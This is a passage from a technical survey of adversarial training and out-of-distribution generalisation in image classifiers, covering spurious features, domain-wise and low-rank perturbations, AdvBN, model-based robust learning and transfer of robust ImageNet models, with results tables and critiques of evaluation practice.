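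Larger networks gave mixed results. A Wide ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 radius of 5 had a 50% larger ImageNet-9 gap than one given standard training, but some of the wide ℓ∞ networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the standard one. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot explain this.

### A spurious feature can help against attacks

Moayeri and colleagues found a case in which relying on spurious features made networks less vulnerable to attacks, contrary to the common view that this reliance is why networks are vulnerable. They tinted CIFAR-10 images, making most images in five classes redder and most in the other five greener, and trained ResNet-18s on them in the standard way. They then attacked the networks on test images with the same pattern of tints.

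The networks were more accurate under attack when the tint was more strongly linked to class. Clean accuracy also rose, but accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much. The tint added 0.25 to every value in one colour channel, about eight times an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so a small perturbation can remove fine detail but not the tint.

The same thing happened with natural backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-9 images and found that accuracy was higher when the backgrounds matched the class than when they were random. In nearly all cases, this gain was larger under attack than without one. High robust accuracy on test data from the training distribution may therefore come partly from relying on a cue that will fail after a domain shift.

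### A model in which ℓ∞ perturbations can help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Their model is a linear classifier for labels of +1 and −1. The core attribute always equals the label, and the spurious attribute equals it with probability ζ. Each attribute produces a Gaussian feature, with mean +μ or −μ and covariance Σ. The separability of a feature is

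$$m=\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

A larger m means that the two clusters overlap less. The core feature has separability m₁ and the spurious one m₂.

Wang, Pan and Wang replace adversarial training with two stages to avoid analysing perturbations that change at every update. They fit one classifier to clean data, perturb the data once against that classifier, and fit a second classifier to the result. They compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious attribute matches the label half the time.

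Without perturbations, the accuracy on each group is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before, and τ measures how much the classifier relies on the spurious feature. The plus sign applies when the spurious attribute agrees with the label. With m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4 and ζ = 0.95, the best classifier for the training data has τ ≈ 0.45. It is right 98% of the time when the attributes agree and 28% when they disagree.

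The table below gives the model's solutions for three cases, with one-dimensional features of variance 1. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.01, as in the paper's theoretical plots. The ℓ2 radius is √2 times as large, following the paper's rule for comparing the norms.

| m₁ (core) | m₂ (spurious) | ζ | Balanced accuracy, clean training | Change with ℓ2 | Change with ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 83.1% | −0.01 points | +0.03 points |
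| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 96.4% | −0.01 points | +0.01 points |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 63.0% | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |

The signs of these effects match the pattern that Wang, Pan and Wang report. ℓ∞ perturbations can help when the correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature is more separable. Perturbations in both norms hurt when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable. But the gains at this radius are at most a few hundredths of a point, and the loss in the third case is more than ten times larger.

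In this model, perturbations under both norms move many of the majority examples closer to the decision boundary. The second classifier can then gain accuracy by relying more on the spurious feature, which is right for those examples. An ℓ∞ perturbation also has a competing effect. It moves both features by the same amount, which weakens the feature with the smaller weight proportionately more. If that is the spurious feature, the classifier relies on it less. An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so only the first, harmful effect remains.

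Wang, Pan and Wang checked their results on synthetic Gaussian data, first with the two-stage method and then with perturbations recomputed at every training step. The patterns were similar, which supports using the two-stage method in place of recomputation when studying linear classifiers. They did not test images, because they had no good way to measure or adjust separability in real data. Results at a radius of 0.01, when the clusters are several units wide, also provide little evidence about radii large enough to resist a serious attack.

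*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a related test on photographs. It trains new models on images altered to change a classifier's answer and does not use the min-max objective. Models trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations relied heavily on the backgrounds. Models trained on realistic-looking alterations did better, and on Waterbirds their worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than with standard training.

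### Where the two papers agree

Both papers find that ℓ2 perturbations tend to increase reliance on spurious features, and that the effect of ℓ∞ perturbations depends on how the core and spurious features compare. They seem to disagree about whether ℓ∞ training can do better than standard training because they start from different baselines. In Moayeri and colleagues' regression model, standard training with unlimited data gives the spurious features no weight, so adversarial training cannot reduce it further. In Wang, Pan and Wang's model, the standard classifier already uses the spurious feature, as image networks do on Waterbirds, so their model is a better guide to cases like the wide ℓ∞-trained networks that relied less on backgrounds.

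The papers also compare the features differently. Multiplying a feature and its noise by ten leaves its separability unchanged but makes it ten times harder to disturb with a perturbation of fixed size. Wang, Pan and Wang hold the noise constant in their theoretical plots, so a more separable feature also has a larger scale, and the plots cannot show whether separability or scale matters.

### What to measure before choosing a norm

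A developer who suspects a particular spurious feature can start by estimating ζ from how often the feature agrees with the label. This requires labels for the feature on at least a sample of the data.

One way to estimate how easily a model can recognise each feature is to freeze a network and train a simple classifier on its internal representation, once to predict the label and once to predict the background. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes both measurements. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy when only its last layer was fitted to validation data. Fine-tuning the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%.

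A network can have low worst-group accuracy even when it has learned to recognise the core feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images, and a network with standard training reached close to 94% accuracy in its worst group. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in its final decision.

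The developer would need to measure scale separately, and could do so by attacking the two simple classifiers and recording the smallest perturbation that changes each one's answer. If the background classifier takes a much larger ℓ∞ perturbation to change than the bird classifier, the linear theory predicts that ℓ∞ training will increase reliance on the background. None of these papers shows that this measurement predicts the outcome for a deep network, so such a result is only a reason to be cautious.

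The most direct check is to train small models with each norm at several radii and compare their worst-group accuracy with that of standard training. Robust accuracy cannot replace worst-group accuracy in this comparison, since a spurious feature may raise robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the best worst-class accuracy works surprisingly well when the validation data have no group labels.

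A developer with group labels for the training data can also minimise the loss on the worst group directly. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with a strong weight penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%, compared with 21.3% for standard training with the same penalty. A developer without group labels can change the perturbation region instead, for instance by sharing one perturbation among all the images from a domain.

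## Reshaping the region to resemble domain shift

Adversarial training usually gives every image its own small perturbation, and this does little to improve domain generalisation. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with standard training on four image collections, each with several domains. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles, VLCS combines four older photo collections, and NICO shows animals and vehicles in different settings, such as on grass or in snow.

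With fixed settings, standard training averaged 71.1% accuracy on domains left out of training, and adversarial training 71.2%. Although the averages were close, adversarial training gained 1.8 points on PACS, where the style changes, and lost 2.5 on NICO, where the setting changes. On NICO, its accuracy also fell sharply as the perturbation radius grew, while accuracy fell much less when a whole domain shared one perturbation. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because backgrounds and styles recur across a domain, so a shared perturbation should resemble them more closely.

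### One perturbation for a whole domain

In 2017 Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single perturbations that made a network misclassify most of the photographs they were added to. They called these universal perturbations. Xin and colleagues adapted the idea to domain generalisation by training against a separate universal perturbation δ_e for each training domain e:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e\ \max_{\|\delta_e\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\,[L(\theta,x+\delta_e,y)]$$

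The method stores one perturbation per domain. At each update, it draws a batch from a domain, moves that domain's perturbation one gradient step towards a higher average loss, and shortens it if it exceeds the radius. It then adds the perturbation to every image in the batch and updates the model. One step is enough because the perturbation carries over from batch to batch.

A shared perturbation can never raise the average loss more than separate ones of the same length, because the separate ones could all be set equal to it. So it behaves better at large radii partly because it is a milder test.

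For small radii, a linear approximation shows what the sharing changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to an image. Under the ℓ2 norm, the two kinds of training add these penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{separate: } \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|_2,\qquad \text{shared: } \varepsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,g\big\|_2$$

Suppose a domain has two images, with gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Each gradient has length 3.16, so the separate penalty is 3.16ε. The average gradient is (0, 1), so the shared penalty is ε. The first components cancel, so the shared penalty depends only on the second component, which is the same for both images. If that component corresponds to the green of a meadow, the model learns to rely less on the meadow. But if nearly every image in the domain shows a cow, the common component may correspond to the cow, and the model would then learn to rely less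 on the cow.

Xin and colleagues connect this penalty to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for an internal representation that lets the same final classifier be optimal in every training domain. The practical version of IRM multiplies the model's output f(x) by a dummy factor and penalises each domain in which changing that factor would lower the average loss. Near any image, a ReLU network is linear, so f(x) = a·x + b for some a and b that depend on the image. With the logistic loss, labels of ±1 and r = y(1 − σ(y f(x))), where σ is the logistic function, the penalties are

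$$\text{shared perturbation: } \big\|\mathbb{E}[r\,a]\big\|_2,\qquad \text{IRM: } \big(\mathbb{E}[r\,(a\cdot x+b)]\big)^2$$

Domain-wise training and IRM both average the same quantity, ra, over a domain, but IRM first multiplies it by the image. If a domain contains a single image and the perturbation is ±εx, the squared change in loss is ε² times the IRM penalty, apart from the bias b. That perturbation makes the whole image slightly brighter or darker, so it is not generally the worst one in the region. The similarity between the formulas does not prove that domain-wise training finds features that hold across domains.

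The measured gains are also narrow. Terra Incognita, in the last column below, contains photos of wild animals taken by cameras at four locations. Coloured MNIST is a digit dataset in which colour predicts the label, but the relation between colour and label changes across domains.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
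| Separate perturbations | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| One perturbation for all domains | 58.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| One perturbation per domain | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 42.0% |

Outside Coloured MNIST, domain-wise training beats standard training by half a point at most. Xin and colleagues also trained on images whose backgrounds came from the same class as the object and tested on images with random backgrounds. Domain-wise training raised accuracy from 71.9% to 72.6%, which is about the same as the sampling error on 4,185 test images.

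The NICO result raises a further doubt because the best setting used very small perturbations, with ℓ2 radii between 0.01 and 0.1. A 224 × 224 colour image, the usual input for these networks, has 150,528 values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.00026, about a fifteenth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. A perturbation this small cannot hide a background. At radii between 1 and 10, accuracy was only 65% to 68%.

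### Low-rank perturbations

Wang and colleagues tried two further restrictions on the shared perturbation. Multiple-perturbation adversarial training (MAT) builds it as a weighted average of k learned perturbations:

$$\delta_e=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\delta_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i=1,\quad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The search takes one gradient step on both the perturbations and their weights. Low-rank decomposed adversarial training (LDAT) instead writes the perturbation to each colour channel of an N × N image as a product of two thin matrices:

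$$\delta_e=AB,\qquad A\in\mathbb{R}^{N\times l},\quad B\in\mathbb{R}^{l\times N},\quad \|\delta_e\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The product has rank at most l, which means that it is a sum of l patterns, each formed by multiplying a vertical profile by a horizontal one. Uniform brightening and straight stripes both have rank 1, whereas an animal's outline needs a much higher rank. For 224 × 224 colour images, the methods have to learn very different amounts:

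| Perturbation | Numbers to learn per domain |
|---|---|
| Separate, for 2,000 images | 301,056,000 |
| MAT with k = 20 | 3,010,580 |
| One unrestricted shared perturbation | 150,528 |
| LDAT with l = 10 | 13,440 |

MAT uses more than one perturbation, but it can reach exactly the same region as a single perturbation shared across the domain. Every image in the domain receives the same weighted average of MAT's perturbations, and a weighted average of points in a ball also lies in the ball.

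The value of k does change the speed of the search. With equal weights, each δ_i receives 1/k of the gradient, so the average moves only 1/k as far per step. This may explain the results better than rank does. On Coloured MNIST, MAT reached 65.4% with k between 5 and 20, but 34.9% with k = 200 and 23.4% with k = 1,000, close to the 28.1% of standard training, as would be expected if the perturbation barely moved. LDAT's accuracy also fell, from 24.9% at l = 200 to 10.3% at l = 1,000. Rank cannot explain that drop, because a 28 × 28 digit image never has a rank above 28.

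In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues tuned each method separately. The last column leaves out Coloured MNIST.

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | VLCS | NICO | Coloured MNIST | Average of first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7% | 62.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% | 28.1% | 72.9% |
| Separate perturbations | 82.6% | 62.1% | 76.2% | 69.7% | 29.1% | 72.7% |
| MAT | 82.3% | 64.5% | 74.6% | 74.2% | 65.4% | 73.9% |
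| LDAT | 82.6% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 73.3% |

Over all five datasets, MAT leads standard training by 8.3 points, but 7.5 of those come from Coloured MNIST. On the other four, the lead is about one point, mostly from OfficeHome, where MAT's standard error is 2.1 points. Coloured MNIST is also the only dataset on which the search could use large perturbations, with ℓ2 radii from 0.1 to 100. The radius was 0.1 on the others, so the earlier doubt about whether the perturbation can hide anything applies to them too.

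Wang and colleagues support their methods with a theorem about a linear classifier that has one core and one spurious feature. Under standard training, a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature rises with the strength of the correlation, but it may not rise when training uses a shared perturbation. However, a lower bound can't show that reliance is small. The theorem also requires a perturbation more than about 80% as large as the spurious feature, although its statement describes their ratio as close to zero.

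### Choosing a model without target data

The Coloured MNIST gains depend on how researchers pick the final model. The dataset has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. When the third domain is the target, colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training domains and in any validation data drawn from them.

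Xin and colleagues report results under both ways of choosing the model:

| Model chosen on | Standard, third domain | Domain-wise, third domain | Standard, average | Domain-wise, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 10.0% | 10.2% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Test domain | 30.0% | 47.5% | 58.5% | 68.4% |

Without data from the target domain, the ten-point gain disappears. Even with that data, the domain-wise model's accuracy on the third domain is below the 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues also used the test domain to choose their Coloured MNIST models. LDAT's 52.5% is close to chance, so the model has stopped following colour but has hardly learned to use shape. MAT's 65.4% is a real improvement, though its standard error is 8.1 points.

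DomainBed, which Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz released in 2020, is designed to make such comparisons fair. It gives every method the same data splits, network and number of random tuning trials, and requires a stated rule for choosing the model. Under these conditions, no method they tested beat standard training by more than about a point on average. Many earlier gains had come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned baseline.

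The domain-wise method fits this pattern. Xin and colleagues report that it averaged 71.2% accuracy across six DomainBed datasets, compared with 70.9% for standard training and 71.8% for CORAL, an older method that aligns the statistics of internal features across domains.

Test data can influence results before model selection, even when the selection rule is sound. Wang and colleagues chose models for PACS on the training domains, but they set MAT's tuning range partly by comparing accuracies on the PACS test domains. The accuracy differences that guided this choice were as large as MAT's final lead of 0.6 points on PACS.

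A stricter alternative is to hold out each training domain in turn as a mock target. Robey chose models this way for PACS and Coloured MNIST in later work on domain generalisation. The approach helps when the mock target differs from the remaining training domains in the way the real target will. It does not help in Coloured MNIST when the third domain is the target, because models that rely on colour still do well on both possible mock targets.

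### Distant examples from a single domain

Shared perturbations lose most of their advantage when there is only one training domain. The domain-wise method then learns only one perturbation, and Xin and colleagues found gains of at most 1.2 points on their four main datasets. On a set of digit tests, average accuracy rose from 49.3% to 52.1%.

In 2018 Riccardo Volpi and colleagues proposed a method specifically for this case. It starts from the penalised objective of Sinha and colleagues, which charges each example for the distance it moves, but measures that distance in the network's last hidden layer instead of in pixels. An image can therefore change a great deal in appearance as long as the network's summary of it stays similar. Training alternates between two phases:

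1. Train the model on the current dataset for a number of steps.
2. Starting from each training image, take several gradient steps that raise the loss minus the charge for distance. Add the result to the dataset with the original label.

Each round adds examples from what Volpi and colleagues call a fictitious target domain. The new images stay in the dataset, so the model trains on several generations of them. The method's weakness is that it measures distance using the network's last layer. If a network recognises cows by the grass, that layer mainly describes the grass, so the penalty on distance discourages the changes to the grass that would train the network to rely on the cow.

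Volpi and colleagues reported gains when they trained on one digit collection and tested on others, but later reruns were less favourable. In Xin and colleagues' comparison, the method did worse than standard training on all four datasets, scoring 69.5% against 72.1% on NICO. Wang and colleagues measured 66.6% against 73.2% on the same dataset. Both groups were proposing competing methods, and neither tested this one under ideal conditions. Wang and colleagues used five search steps instead of the original 15, and Xin and colleagues trained it for 5,000 iterations on NICO but trained their own method for 8,000.

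### Changing the style inside the network

A convolutional network splits an image into channels, each responding to a particular pattern. Work on style transfer has shown that the mean and spread of each channel carry much of an image's style, including its colours and textures, so replacing these statistics can make a photograph look like a painting. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (Wu, Shu and colleagues, 2020) uses this for adversarial training. Its method, adversarial batch normalisation (AdvBN), searches for the most damaging change to these statistics.

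Let f be the values in one channel and μ their mean over the batch. AdvBN replaces f by

$$f_{\text{adv}}=\delta_\sigma\,(f-\mu)+\delta_\mu\,\mu,\qquad |\delta_\sigma-1|\le\varepsilon,\quad |\delta_\mu-1|\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose a channel contains the values 1 and 3, so that μ = 2. With δ_σ = 0.5 and δ_μ = 1.5, the values become 2.5 and 3.5. The difference between them halves and their average rises, much as fog reduces contrast and brightens a scene.

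The factors are the same for every image in the batch. The ResNet-50 layer Wu and colleagues used has 256 channels, so the search covers only 512 numbers. It takes six PGD steps of 0.2 with ε = 1.1, which lets each factor range from −0.1 to 2.1. The search can therefore erase a channel's contrast, double it or slightly reverse it.

Training starts from an ordinary ImageNet network and runs for 20 epochs, updating only the layers after the perturbed one. The loss adds the losses on clean and perturbed features, with separate normalisation statistics for each. This protects clean accuracy, which rose from 76.1% to 77.0%.

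In the table, the ImageNet-C score is an error relative to a reference network, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy on photographs with Instagram filters, on sketches, and on images repainted in the style of random artworks.

| Training | ImageNet-C error score | Filters | Sketches | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 67.2% | 24.1% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 73.7 | 68.2% | 25.3% | 9.1% |
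| AdvBN | 72.7 | 69.5% | 27.9% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 68.4 | 70.4% | 28.5% | 11.2% |
| AugMix and AdvBN | 64.6 | 71.1% | 28.7% | 13.6% |

The row for pixel perturbations is a fair baseline because, like AdvBN, it starts from a standard network and keeps separate statistics for perturbed images. Changing what the search perturbs improved every score. AdvBN also lowered the error score from 66 to 63 under fog and from 71 to 66 under reduced contrast. These are the two corruptions on which pixel perturbations did the most harm in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier.

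The benefit varies with the type of shift. Adding AdvBN to AugMix raised the error rate under the strongest motion blur from 71% to 80%. In networks that also used automatic data augmentation, moving the perturbation one stage deeper raised accuracy on sketches from 30.3% to 33.2% and on repainted images from 14.1% to 19.5%, but worsened the ImageNet-C score from 68.6 to 70.0. The best layer to perturb therefore depends on the shift a developer expects.

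Wu and colleagues also tested street-scene segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They trained each network on one simulated scene in one condition, then tested it on other combinations of scene, season, weather and time of day. When the training scene was a city in spring, the average overlap with the correct regions across the nine other conditions was 32.6% with standard training, 35.8% with pixel-based adversarial training and 38.9% with AdvBN. When it was a highway at dawn, the averages were 39.2%, 40.7% and 42.6%. Both adversarial versions had the same additional training, so comparing them with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the baseline.

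### Learned models of weather and lighting

Sometimes the developer knows which change to expect. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) replaced the sum x + δ with a function G that applies a realistic change, such as snow, whose form and severity depend on δ:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L\big(\theta,G(x,\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

If G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is a norm ball, this is ordinary adversarial training. For rotations, G is a known formula and δ is the angle. No formula turns a sunny street into a snowy one, so Robey and colleagues learn that change from two sets of images, one sunny and one snowy. The images need no labels, and the two sets need not show the same streets. They use MUNIT, an image-translation network that learns to separate an image's content from its style and to recombine the content with a new style. In most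 of the experiments, δ is a style code of eight numbers, so the region has eight dimensions instead of thousands, yet it contains very large changes in pixels.

With G fixed, the classifier can train in three ways. Random search draws several style codes and keeps those with the highest loss. Gradient search applies PGD to the style code, so G must be differentiable. Plain augmentation draws random codes and trains on all of them. All three also include the clean images in the loss.

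Robey and colleagues tested whether mild conditions can prepare a model for severe ones. They learned G from traffic-sign images without snow and with light snow, then tested the classifier on images taken in a blizzard, and did the same for three other conditions. The baselines had an advantage over the model-based classifier because they trained on labelled images of the mild condition.

| Strongest level of | Standard | Adversarial, pixels | Model-based, random search |
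|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Lost colour | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

The gains over standard training, between about 8 and 23 points, seem to come mainly from G and not from the worst-case search. In seven tests on house numbers and traffic signs, where G had learned from unlabelled images of the target condition, the average accuracies were as follows:

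| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 49.0% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 48.1% |
| Model-based, plain augmentation | 68.5% |
| Model-based, random search | 69.4% |
| Model-based, gradient search | 64.2% |

Plain augmentation does better on average than gradient search and almost as well as random search. The gap with random search is small partly because the published procedure is close to plain augmentation in practice. It compares total losses for whole batches instead of choosing the worst code for each image. If losses vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, keeping the worst of ten draws for a batch of 100 raises the average loss by only about 0.15. Choosing separately for each image would raise it by about 1.5.

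A learned G can also work on new data. With random search, a G that learned a brightness change from one collection of traffic signs raised classifiers' accuracy on darkened signs in another collection from 47.6% to 73.0%. Two such models can be applied in sequence, which raised accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2% on ImageNet photographs with both fog and a change in contrast.

The comparison on ImageNet-C is less reliable. Robey and colleagues learned G on ten classes and trained classifiers on 50 others. Under increased brightness, accuracy rose from 26.9% with standard training to 53.0% with model-based augmentation. But the AugMix baseline scored only 0.6% to 1.1% on brightness, contrast and snow, below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes. Wu and colleagues measured 60% to 75% for AugMix on brightness with a thousand classes, so the low scores seem more likely to come from a failed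 training run than from a weakness of AugMix.

### Training on several norms

Another way to reshape the region is to combine norm balls. For each image, the objective takes the highest loss found in any of them:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

The simplest search attacks the image separately under each norm and keeps the worst result. A variant trains on the average of the losses instead of the largest. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* combines the norms in a single search that tries the best move under each norm at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

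A union of norm balls protects against more kinds of attack but covers few additional natural shifts. Typical radii for a CIFAR-10 image are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The slight brightening from the first section lies outside all three balls, with an ℓ1 size of 307. The corruption tests described earlier also suggest that a union adds little, since adding ℓ2 perturbations to the Generalist method's training mixture barely changed its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

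*Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (November 2025) addresses attack types missing from training. It fine-tunes a model on a changing mixture of attacks. A multi-armed bandit chooses the mixture, balancing trying every option against repeating those that have worked best. This may prevent training from neglecting one attack while it improves resistance to another. However, resistance to an unfamiliar attack is different from accuracy in an unfamiliar domain, where the changes are larger and aren't chosen to fool the model.

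### What each method has to know in advance

The methods differ most in the information they require.

| Method | What changes | What limits the change | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-wise training, MAT, LDAT | Pixels, identically across a domain | ℓ2 radius, and rank for LDAT | Domain labels |
| Volpi and colleagues | Whole images | Charge for distance in the last hidden layer | One source domain |
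| AdvBN | Mean and spread of each channel | Range of the factors | A pre-trained network |
| Model-based training | Weather, lighting or another chosen condition | Range of the style code | A formula for the change, or images that show it |
| Several norms | Pixels, separately for each image | One radius per norm | Nothing beyond the training set |

Images of the expected shift help most in these experiments. They allow gains of ten or twenty points, even when they are unlabelled and show only a mild form of the condition. Domain labels help much less, adding about a point on photographs. AdvBN needs neither, but it assumes that the shift will look like a change of style. There is no particular reason to expect it to help when the background changes, such as when a model trained on cows in meadows is tested on cows on beaches.

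Every method also has a strength setting that can't be chosen from the training data alone. As AdvBN's search became stronger, accuracy on shifted images rose and then fell, while clean accuracy only fell. Choosing the strength on clean validation images would therefore favour a search that is too weak. A hospital waiting for a new scanner could use a few unlabelled scans from a similar machine to learn G, but would still need some labelled scans to choose how strongly to apply it.

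## Moving a robust model to a new domain

A developer who needs a model for a new domain may start from a network that someone else trained adversarially. The network's internal features seem to suit the new task better than a standard network's when the developer can retrain it on labelled examples from the new domain, but not when the model has to work there as it is. The network also usually keeps some of its resistance to attack, even without retraining.

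### Better features for new tasks

Transfer learning adapts a network trained on one task to another task. The developer can freeze the network and train a new linear classifier in place of its final layer, which is called fixed-feature transfer, or retrain every layer on the new task, which is called full fine-tuning.

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared both approaches. They trained four versions of ResNet on ImageNet, both standardly and adversarially at a range of ℓ2 radii, and transferred them to 12 other image datasets. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images for the best network and radius on each dataset.

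| New task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Car models | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
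| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With fixed features, the robust networks were more accurate than standard networks on all 12 tasks. The average gain was 5.2 points, or 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets. With full fine-tuning, which gives higher accuracy, the average gain was less than a point. Robust networks were also better starting points for object detection and for outlining objects in images, at least with the best perturbation radius.

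The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspect that the images' level of detail matters. Enlarging a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224 turns each pixel into a block of 49, which makes a change to one original pixel seven times as large in the ℓ2 norm. A network trained not to respond to small changes can still respond to that one. In a full-size photograph, the detail that separates two aircraft models may be too small for the same network to respond to. When Salman and colleagues shrank all the images to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again, the other tasks also did best at larger radii. However, image size is only a rough measure of detail, and they don't regard the test as conclusive.

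### Why a less accurate network can transfer better

Robust networks can transfer better than standard ones despite lower ImageNet accuracy, although earlier work had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better. With standard training, one architecture reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 96.1% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. With adversarial training at a perturbation radius of 3, it reached only 56.8% on ImageNet but 97.3% on CIFAR-10.

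Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness both improve transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness while lowering accuracy. To test this, they held the perturbation radius at 3 and varied the architecture. Differences in ImageNet accuracy then explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for standard networks. This result fits the proposal, but it comes from only six architectures.

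It is less clear why robustness helps. An image can be roughly reconstructed from a robust network's features but not from a standard network's, so robust features may keep more of the visible content that a new task needs. Relying less on texture doesn't seem to be enough to explain the benefit. Training on images repainted in the style of artworks also discourages the use of texture, but networks trained this way transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every dataset in the comparison.

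Francisco Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2020, but found that the advantage of robust models was greatest when the new task had few labelled examples. Architecture matters too. In tests by Salman and colleagues, standard ResNets eventually stopped improving as they were made wider, while robust ones kept improving. In 2022 Yutaro Yamada and Mayu Otani found that an ordinary Swin transformer, when transferred to object detection, kept more of its robustness to image corruptions than convolutional networks trained specifically for that robustness. A developer may therefore gain more from a better architecture than from robust pre-training.

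### Without labels from the new domain

In domain generalisation, the model can't be retrained on the target domain. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested this case under DomainBed's rules in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They started from a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 and trained it on all but one domain of each dataset, giving equal weight to clean images and images perturbed by five-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

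Accuracy on unperturbed images from the unseen domain fell on all four standard datasets, from 80.2% to 75.3% on PACS, from 58.9% to 52.2% on OfficeHome, from 74.6% to 69.2% on VLCS and from 44.1% to 27.5% on Terra Incognita. TRADES did even worse on three of them. In the earlier low-rank comparison, separate perturbations had barely reduced accuracy on average, but the ℓ2 radius was mostly 0.1. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm about 30 times as large on images of this size.

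Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the contrast with transfer learning to the missing target labels. With labelled target images, one can train a new final layer to use whichever features work in the target domain. Without them, the model has to use the weights that worked on the source domains. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used adversarial training at different stages. Salman and colleagues used it during pre-training on ImageNet, and Alhamoud and colleagues during the later training on the source domains. Yi and colleagues found small gains from adversarial pre-training with no labelled corrupted images, which suggests that the timing matters as well.

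### How much resistance survives

With fixed features, there is a simple reason to expect some resistance to carry over. If g(x) is the list of features and w the weights of the new classifier for one class, a perturbation can change that class's score by at most

$$|w\cdot g(x+\delta)-w\cdot g(x)|\ \le\ \|w\|_2\,\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2$$

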